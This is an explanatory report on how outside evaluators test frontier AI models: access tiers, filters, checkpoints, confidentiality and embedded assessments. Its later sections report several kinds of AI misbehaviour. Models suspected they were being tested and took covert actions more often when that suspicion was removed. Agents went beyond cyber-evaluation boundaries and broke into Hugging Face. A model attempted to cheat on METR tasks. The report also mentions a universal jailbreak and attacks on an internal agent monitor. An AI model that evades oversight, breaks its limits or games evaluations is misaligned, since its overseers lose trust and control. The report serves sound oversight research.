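# What external evaluators test when they reach frontier AI models through served endpoints

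## What stands between a tester's request and the model's answer?

An external evaluation is a test of an AI model by an organisation other than its developer, usually to learn whether the model could do serious harm or whether its safeguards work. Most external evaluations cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies seldom share a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up, so external evaluators work much as paying customers do. They send text to a served endpoint, a network address at which the developer's computers run the model, and get text back. Other software, most of it the developer's, sits between the evaluator and the model, and some of it changes the answer.

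Few organisations do this work. METR, a non-profit in California, measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models for cyber, biological and other dangers and tries to break their safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for national security risks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio specialises in biological risk and Irregular in cyber risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) names all six among the company's outside partners and says the company has supported independent evaluations since the launch of GPT-4.

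### How a set of weights becomes a product

The developer first pretrains the model by having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text and adjusting its weights based on its errors. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training on examples and graded answers then turns it into an assistant that can use tools and reason before it replies.

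Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A developer that omits it, or trains against it, gets a helpful-only variant, which OpenAI defines as a model that answers any request, even a harmful one. This variant has its own weights. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests or answers, and the developer can disable them without changing the main model's weights. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes both layers for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI trained to refuse clearly malicious requests and also placed under automated monitors.

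During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Anyone who tests before release tests an earlier checkpoint, and the developer may still be training the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can change significantly during a 20-day testing window, perhaps so much that the tested version no longer resembles the deployed one. For the release, the developer picks a checkpoint, puts it behind an endpoint, adds the surrounding software and names the result.

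### The path of one request

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a deliberately vulnerable computer. The evaluator's software sends a first request describing the target and the available tools.

The request carries a key, and the endpoint looks up what the developer allows the key's owner to use. An evaluator can check its own access tier. OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, a programme that loosens safeguards for vetted cybersecurity teams, describes two tiers. Customers in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but only standard safeguards on Astra; the upper tier, Daybreak Red, loosens Astra as well. Approved customers must also enable the programme for the request. Earlier models defaulted to the highest tier available to the customer, but starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, a request that omits the setting gets standard refusals, so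 an evaluator that reuses an old script on the new model could lose its reduced refusals. Anthropic instead gives the model a different name for each level of access. Its *Release notes* present Claude Mythos 5.2 as having the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5.2, but only for organisations that have passed verification.

The system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the user's message, comes next. An evaluator that uses the API (the interface through which programs reach a model) writes its own system prompt or leaves it out. In the consumer apps, the developer writes it. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps start every conversation with one, and that Anthropic's periodic updates to it do not apply to the API. A question typed into the app therefore reaches the model with different instructions than the same question sent by a test script. Anthropic publishes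 a version of its core prompt. If a developer does not, the evaluator has to ask for it, and Charnock and colleagues include the system prompt in the minimum a company might disclose.

The input classifier screens what is about to reach the model. On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results as well as the user's words. A test can therefore trip the filter with something a tool has fetched. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of refusal:

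- cyber harm
- biological harm
- help with building competing models
- attempts to extract the model's reasoning
- a general category for other policy areas

The refusal arrives as a normal response with a label, not as an error, so software that doesn't read the label could mark it as a wrong answer. Anthropic also warns that benign cybersecurity work can trigger the cyber category, so a test that imitates an attack may well trigger it too.

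OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model for a user or a whole organisation, so one test run can disrupt later ones. In both companies' systems, the developer sets the thresholds. The evaluator sees that a request was blocked, and perhaps the category, but not how close its other requests came to being blocked.

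Some endpoints contain a router, software that decides which of several models will answer. Microsoft's *How to run evals for the model router* (2026) describes one that picks among 28 models for every prompt, based on signals such as complexity and task type. With a fallback, a second model answers only after a safeguard has withheld the request from the first. Anthropic's apps switch models in this way by default and tell the user. On its API the caller has to opt in, and the response then names the model that answered, so an evaluator can see the switch if its software records that field. UK AISI's documentation for Inspect, its evaluation software, shows how to set a fallback for a run of Claude Fable 5. Inspect accepts up to three fallback models, but the documentation gives Claude Opus 4.8 as the only one that Anthropic permits for Fable 5. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, when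 the company began rerouting flagged requests in Codex, its coding agent, it notified users only in the latest alpha version of the command-line client, with other clients to follow.

Most frontier models reason before they answer, and the caller can set how much through a parameter usually named effort. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models lists levels from "none" to "max", with defaults and permitted values that differ by model. Leaving a setting out can therefore also affect the result. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that when a request has no thinking setting, Claude Opus 5.5 reasons and Claude Opus 4.8 does not. If the caller changes the setting in the middle of a chain of tool calls, the API turns reasoning off for that request without returning an error. The evaluator also sets a token limit, and hidden reasoning counts against it. A model can use up the limit before it writes a visible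 word, so OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens.

An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop the response partway. Anthropic tells customers to discard the incomplete response. This makes scoring difficult for evaluators, because half of a working exploit is neither a success nor a failure of the model.

Evaluators usually see at most a summary of a model's reasoning. Anthropic's API never returns the raw chain of thought, the model's unedited reasoning text. It returns a summary written by a different model or, by default on recent models, an empty field. OpenAI's API does not show reasoning tokens either. Some evaluators get more by agreement. METR and Apollo have used reasoning traces in their tests of OpenAI's models since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

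The model often responds with a request to run a command. It cannot run anything itself, so it needs a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that executes the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the next request. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* calls this cycle the "agent loop". The evaluator controls and sees all of its own scaffold, including what it keeps in memory and when it ends an attempt. A vendor scaffold such as Codex leaves more of those decisions to the developer. Switching scaffolds may also change the filters, because OpenAI applies different cyber safeguards in Codex and in the API. A long task can take hundreds of turns of the loop, and each new request goes back through the endpoint with the last command's output.

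### Which layers a test needs

Whether a filter interferes with a test or is what is being tested depends on the type of test. A capability test measures what a model can do when evaluators try hard to get its best performance, an effort they call elicitation. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do without being pushed, such as whether it deceives its user. A safeguard test checks whether the protections hold against a determined attacker.

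| Layer | Capability test | Propensity test | Safeguard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Off, if the model would refuse the tasks | On, as released | On, as released |
| Safety classifiers | Off | Off to study the model, on to study the product | On, as released |
| System prompt | Whatever helps most | Realistic | The product's |
| Fallback model | Off | Off to study the model, on to study the product | On, as released |
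| Effort and budget | High | As in ordinary use | What the attacker could afford |
| Scaffold | The strongest available | Realistic tools and surroundings | The attacker's own |
| Raw reasoning | Useful for spotting refusals and deliberate underperformance | Close to essential | Helpful to the tester, absent for a real attacker |

Evaluators in cybersecurity and biosafety tested early versions of OpenAI's models both with and without mitigations. While testing GPT-5.5's safeguards, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, one attack pattern that worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a scaffold that carried the pattern from turn to turn. OpenAI argues that testing only single prompts would have supported a narrower claim.

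The propensity column has weaker support. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage routine in which companies assess capabilities first and mitigations second. OpenAI sorts the claims behind evaluations into capability, safeguard performance and comparison between models. It excludes propensity in a footnote, saying that nobody yet understands well enough how the scaffold affects such tests. Apollo's work on GPT-5.5 shows why propensity is difficult to test. Apollo gave the model reason to think that high scores might lead the developer to block its deployment or make it unlearn things. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, against 0% in the comparison condition. Without the raw reasoning, Apollo would have seen only the correct answers,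 which looked reassuring.

### The tested configuration

A score belongs to the whole arrangement that produced it, which can be written as a function:

score = f(checkpoint, variant, system prompt, filters, routing, effort, scaffold, budget, scoring rule)

Together, the nine entries make up the tested configuration. "Variant" means whether the model is the released kind or a helpful-only one, and "budget" covers tokens, time and number of attempts. OpenAI recommends that reports state much the same things: the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards, budget and checks on scoring. Its list has no separate entry for the checkpoint or for routing, so a report could follow it without identifying which weights produced the answers. Models also choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same configuration can end differently.

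An invented example shows what the entries do. Two testers each run "Model M" 20 times on the same task, which is to break into a machine on a closed network and read a secret file.

Tester A uses the public endpoint with filters on, default effort, a simple scaffold and a limit of 2 million tokens per attempt. Six attempts succeed, six end when a classifier blocks a request, five run out of tokens, and the model gives up on three. A reports 6 out of 20, or 30%. If A had excluded the blocked attempts as invalid, the result would have been 6 out of 14, or 43%. If A had turned on a fallback to an older model, and that model had finished two of the blocked attempts, the result would have been 8 out of 20, or 40%, with two of the successes partly due to the older model.

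Tester B evaluates a pre-release checkpoint with the filters off and effort set to maximum. B has 20 million tokens per attempt and uses a scaffold that condenses old material to save space. B succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts and reports a success rate of 80%.

Neither tester has made a mistake, and the 50-point difference between their scores does not divide neatly among the layers. If A switches off only the filters, the six blocked attempts continue, but four of them run out of tokens and two succeed, for a score of 40%. If A raises only the token budget, three of the five attempts that had run out of tokens succeed, for a score of 45%. If A makes both changes, those five attempts succeed, and so do three of the four that would otherwise have passed the filters and then run out of tokens. A then scores 70%, a gain of 40 points, while the separate gains add up to only 25. The remaining 10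 points might come from the checkpoint, the effort setting or the scaffold, or from luck, since each tester made 20 attempts and 10 points is only two successes.

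## What access do external evaluators get?

In the invented example, Tester B used a pre-release checkpoint with the filters off. A real evaluator can do that only if the developer agrees, and the access developers grant has varied by evaluator and model. An evaluator can set only the parts of the tested configuration that the developer lets it change, and it often has to rely on the developer's description of the rest.

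### Degrees of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: the model itself, information about the model, and time. They describe four degrees of access to the model itself.

An evaluator without access before release tests the same product that everyone else can buy. Safeguards may hide what the model can do, and rate limits, which cap a customer's requests, may keep the evaluator from making enough attempts for a reliable result. If the model has a dangerous capability, the evaluator finds it only after the public has the model.

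Black-box access lets the evaluator send requests to the model before release and read the output, but not look inside the model. Charnock and colleagues also include in this category checkpoints from different points in training, helpful-only variants, the raw chain of thought and the ability to switch off safety classifiers. Despite its advantages, Tester B had only black-box access.

Grey-box access covers part of the system's inner workings. The evaluator might see how the safety classifiers responded to each request, or fine-tune the model by training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting alone does not. The evaluator might also get log-probabilities, which indicate how likely the model was to produce each possible next token.

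Log-probabilities can greatly reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question about pathogens without reasoning first, and picks the right letter 10% of the time. An evaluator who asks 20 times has a 12% chance of never seeing the right answer (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), and the estimate from 20 attempts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points (√(0.1 × 0.9 / 20) ≈ 0.07). With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the 10% from a single response. Log-probabilities help much less with agent tasks, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on what the tools return.

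White-box access lets the evaluator see everything the model computes. This includes activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text, and gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. The evaluator can look for signs of deception that don't appear in the visible text, or alter the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes. It can also test the safety classifiers separately from the model. Charnock and colleagues expect this level of access to produce the most accurate evaluations.

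Stephen Casper, one of Charnock's co-authors, argued with other colleagues in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues repeat two of their reasons. Evaluators can sample only some of the possible inputs, so their findings depend on which prompts they think of. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, so an evaluator who never types the trigger won't see it. The evidence for white-box methods comes mostly from open models, though. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried them on a closed one.

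### What evaluators have received

METR lists 15 reports on model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. It did 12 of these evaluations in partnership with the developer and the other three without any company involvement. Those three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose developers publish the weights.

Details of access to closed models come from the evaluators or the developers. METR began its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a list of what OpenAI had supplied. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to models they were using internally. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's experts tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user.

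| Test | What the evaluator received | Time and terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Early access, then the released product | Voluntary agreement | OpenAI |
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | Early checkpoints, raw reasoning, some of OpenAI's own results | Confidentiality agreement; OpenAI reviewed the report before publication | OpenAI |
| Apollo and AISI on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Access before release | A week or less | Charnock and colleagues |
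| METR on four developers' internal models, early 2026 | Each developer's most capable internal models, with raw reasoning | Four-week assessment window; METR states whether redactions mattered | METR |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning, a guide to setting up Codex, answers to a questionnaire | Confidentiality agreement; OpenAI had to approve the report | METR |
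| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Access in partnership with Anthropic | METR accepts no pay | METR |

METR's report does not define "railfree". The word suggests fewer safeguards, but it could mean a helpful-only variant or the ordinary model with its classifiers turned off. Readers also need to know which checkpoint an evaluator had. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates, so a single evaluation may mix results from several sets of weights.

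AISI and CAISI have had deeper access to safeguards than to models. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the two institutes several versions of their classifiers, details of how the safeguards were built, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. Unlike ordinary customers, testers with the scores can see how close each attempt came to getting through and adjust the next one. This grey-box access to the classifiers gives testers no additional access to the main model.

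Even with good access, an evaluator may not get a usable measurement. METR considered none of its time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, because they varied widely depending on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. It still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

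### Testing time and the standards

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators often get much less. Apollo and AISI had a quarter of that time or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or rerun tests that failed. They use existing prompts and public benchmarks instead, which find the obvious problems. Short testing therefore tends to lower capability scores, and a low score from a one-week test is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. More information from the developer helps only if the evaluators have time to read and use it.

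The Code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Access Level 1, their reading of the Code's minimum, combines black-box access, basic information and at least 20 business days. It includes helpful-only variants, raw reasoning and the option to turn the classifiers off. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the classifiers' responses, and Level 3 adds white-box access and more than 20 business days. They think developers could offer Level 2 today, but acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they had only public information about what evaluators receive.

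Their minimum requires little information from developers. For internal test results, a developer can meet it by making statements about the results without showing them. In 2025, for example, OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It requires enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is examining, so stronger claims require more access. The same access could be enough for a test of chemistry knowledge but far too little for a test of deception. The standard also recommends that evaluators receive the system prompt, information about training, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities where these are relevant.

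### Confidentiality and publication

Pre-release testers see things that developers want to keep secret, so they sign confidentiality agreements. In excerpts that OpenAI published from its agreements in November 2025, the confidential material includes its non-public models, their outputs and any work the evaluator produced with them. Evaluators may publish their work for research purposes, but only after OpenAI approves it in writing.

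The definition of "non-public" matters for the results in the table because it covers versions and snapshots that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. On a literal reading, outputs from an early checkpoint or a helpful-only variant stay confidential after the launch, because OpenAI never releases those versions to the public. Another excerpt frees most information, except trade secrets, after two years and does not restrict academic publications based on the publicly available version. Evaluators can therefore publish freely about the released model, but they need permission to publish about the variant that best shows what the model can do.

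METR wrote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that reviewers would check its GPT-5.6 Sol report for confidential information and would not judge its conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. It called the evaluation an excellent step forward but told readers not to treat it as formal oversight.

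Payment is another possible source of pressure. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or model credits, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access and tokens.

### The case for deeper access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, bases its case on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested and behave differently. A model capable of deception could behave well until its release if it suspects a test. Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume this awareness is always present and always affects black-box results.

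The best support comes from an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on o3, in which the researchers edited the model's reasoning and measured how often it acted covertly. Removing passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only send requests could not have separated the effect of the model's suspicion that it was being tested from the rest of its behaviour.

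The chain of thought reveals that a model suspects it is being tested only if the model writes this down. When Anthropic examined the activations of its own model Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for stated awareness. Inferences from activations can be wrong, but the gap is large enough that a reasoning trace with no mention of testing is poor evidence that the model mistook the test for real use.

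Apollo's own practice fits this view. It gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, one of several models that it says speculated during tests about being tested. A score for such a model would partly have measured how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

Apollo asks developers to give evaluators the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, variants with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer can suppress evaluation awareness inside the model during its own tests, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Apollo wants outsiders to have an endpoint that does the same. More generally, it wants external evaluators to get the kinds of access that internal testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need them. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, since testing models for deception is its business. But developers have already built these tools for themselves,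 so the remaining objection is mainly to letting outsiders use them.

### The security case for limits

Log-probabilities let an evaluator draw many fewer samples, but they can also reveal a model's size and details of its design. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only variant to plan a real cyberattack, and that an evaluator that works for several developers could unintentionally pass knowledge between them.

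Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, give the most systematic account of such risks. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They name seven categories:

- model theft
- capability reconstruction
- model manipulation
- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards
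- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that persists

Their matrix pairs these with six types of access, from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure, and gives each pair an indicative severity rating. A developer can then match its precautions to the access each test needs, instead of refusing everything beyond the API.

Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on expert judgement, holding three workshops in late 2025 and drawing on 39 experts, some from frontier developers. Google supported the project. The researchers describe the matrix as a work in progress and note the gap between risks that are publicly known and those that are only possible. They recommend ordinary security controls, such as access that expires and permissions no wider than the job requires, and assign each one to the developer, the evaluator or both.

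OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two of its outside testing partners had found incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. It attributed the incidents to a combination of test configurations, controls and more capable models, and noted that some cyber evaluations deliberately lower the safeguards. An evaluator that asks for a model with its filters off therefore also needs a test environment that can contain it.

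Both sides propose similar remedies. Apollo suggests protected, isolated environments for the most sensitive work. Charnock and colleagues point to interfaces that offer some white-box tools while keeping the weights on the developer's servers, and to evaluations on the developer's premises.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR described the balance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess as lopsided.

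Earlier work had shown that access to people and documents can add to what model tests reveal. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of a later Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic relied on, weaknesses that no endpoint score would have revealed.

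Anthropic moved first. In October, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and would pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

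The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, gives evaluators more independence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

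METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed up four assessors. It published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, and IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assessors' tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from graded attempts. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internal workings, will analyse training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

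Critics quickly called this less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could often approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose the staff they spoke to. The newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The terms support much of this criticism. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing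 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give each organization's side.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Conversations with staff | Open, except on customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | Pre-approved researchers |
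| Limits on publication | Removals in narrow, agreed categories | Removal of confidential information; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Removal of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Source | Infobae | Apollo Research, Boise State Public Radio, thezvi | Transluce, Mother Jones |

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

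The pilots improve on the older agreements in one respect, because assessors can publicly describe the limits they work under. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it will document its working conditions according to AEF-1. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public version of its findings will cover only released models.

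Time also limits what insiders can learn. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones reports that they had six days there in total and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. By contrast, METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several previously unknown weaknesses.

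Embedded evaluators with access to a developer's records could also check which checkpoint an endpoint served and which filters were active when outsiders ran the tests they published scores for. Neither company has announced that embedded evaluators will do this.

### Which government tests first

Governments can restrict access too. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to give the new models to AISI until US authorities had tested them. Politico's unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had responded to Kelly's request for confirmation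 by publication.

According to Kelly, it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. If the American tests run until the launch, AISI has to start with the released product or with whatever special access the developer grants afterwards. METR's report on Opus 5.5 is dated the day of the launch, so METR, a private non-profit in California, had the model before the public did. If the reports are right, the British government's testers did not have that early access.

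## Is the tested checkpoint the model that ships?

A developer can keep changing a model's weights until launch, while evaluators with early access are testing it. The released model then has the same name as the one in the evaluators' report but different weights. Late changes are probably often minor, as developers usually reply, but in two well-known cases, from 2024 and 2025, a version that the public never received scored far above the released one.

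### Why testers get unfinished models

The tested checkpoint can differ from the model that ships mainly because testing takes time. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and sent OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and the model launched on 7 August. These dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of public statements. Claude Opus 4.6 researched it and miclchen spot-checked it, so the dates are less certain than ones taken from the original reports. If they are right, the model launched 20 business days after METR got access. Giving testers the final weights for that long would mean holding back a finished model for a month. Developers instead hand over the best version they have and keep training. This also helps safety, because they can still act on what testers find.

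Further reinforcement learning, for example, can change the model between testing and release. A few more weeks of it can improve the skills being trained, such as coding, and can also shift habits that nobody set out to train. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model's awareness of being graded increased during training. An evaluator who measured that awareness early would probably have underestimated it.

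The developer may also add refusal training late, once it knows which requests cause problems. A later checkpoint can then score lower on a test of dangerous knowledge because it refuses more questions, even if it has lost none of that knowledge.

Finally, the developer may compress the model to make it cheaper to serve. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so a trillion weights take up 1 terabyte at 8 bits each instead of 2 terabytes at 16. The rounding barely changes most answers, but it slightly shifts the probability of each next token, and in a long task one different command can change the rest of the attempt. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the larger one, which produces entirely new weights. Developers seldom disclose whether they compressed a model after outsiders tested it.

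Developers can follow these changes more easily than outsiders can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company generally evaluates several snapshots (its word for checkpoints) during training, then judges the model's risk from the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. Comparing snapshots showed, for example, that Opus 5 had become less condescending towards users. An outside tester with a single checkpoint cannot see such trends.

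### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI has published results for two checkpoints of one model on "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a simulated network that the model has to attack. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each attempt ends when the model finishes or uses up its budget of 100 million tokens.

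In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed the range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps. It failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

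Doubling the success rate sounds like a large improvement, but ten attempts say little about a success rate. Fisher's exact test shows how little. The two checkpoints together succeeded 9 times in 20 attempts. Suppose the checkpoints were equally good, so that the 9 successes fell among the 20 attempts by chance. The probability that exactly *k* of them would belong to the first checkpoint is

P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

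where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 3 to 6, in either direction, is 62,120 / 167,960, or about 0.37. Two identical checkpoints would therefore differ by this much or more in over a third of such comparisons. By the usual standard, which requires a probability below 0.05, the newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes against the older one's 3. Even 8 would have given a probability of 0.07.

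By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. Those attempts could use up to 8.4 billion tokens.

The "Cooling Tower" result makes a real improvement more likely. AISI's April report does not give the number of attempts on that range. If there were ten, the result went from 0 of 10 to 3 of 10, which has a p-value of 0.21 by itself. Combining the two ranges in one exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but short of the usual standard for significance. This comparison also assumes that only the checkpoint changed between the two rounds, which AISI's reports do not confirm.

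A modest change in the model could also produce a large change in this kind of score. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and the model had to pass each one on its first try, a 96.3% chance of passing each step would give it a 30% chance of completing the range (0.963³² ≈ 0.30), and a 98.4% chance per step would give it a 60% chance. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the score. Real attacks allow retries and have steps of varying difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative. But a developer could fairly call a change minor even if it had a large effect on the score.

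The average number of steps completed is a better measure for comparing checkpoints because it also counts progress in failed attempts. A tester who records only completed attempts treats a run that stops at step 31 the same as one that stops at step 2.

Anthropic also rolled out the newer checkpoint to partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. After that, the April figures described an older checkpoint that partners were no longer limited to.

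AISI's figures for GPT-5.5 also differ, and it is less clear why. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, gives AISI's result on the 32-step range as 1 of 10 attempts, while AISI's May report gives 3 of 10. AISI does not comment on the difference. A new checkpoint, additional attempts or a different setup could explain it, and so could chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.58). Without a label identifying the weights tested each time, readers cannot tell whether the second result updates the first or describes a different model.

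### Which weights outsiders saw

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, have become more explicit about which snapshot was tested. The cards for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all state that results come from the final snapshot unless otherwise specified. This default mostly covers Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that external evaluators test different iterations of the model, with or without harmlessness training.

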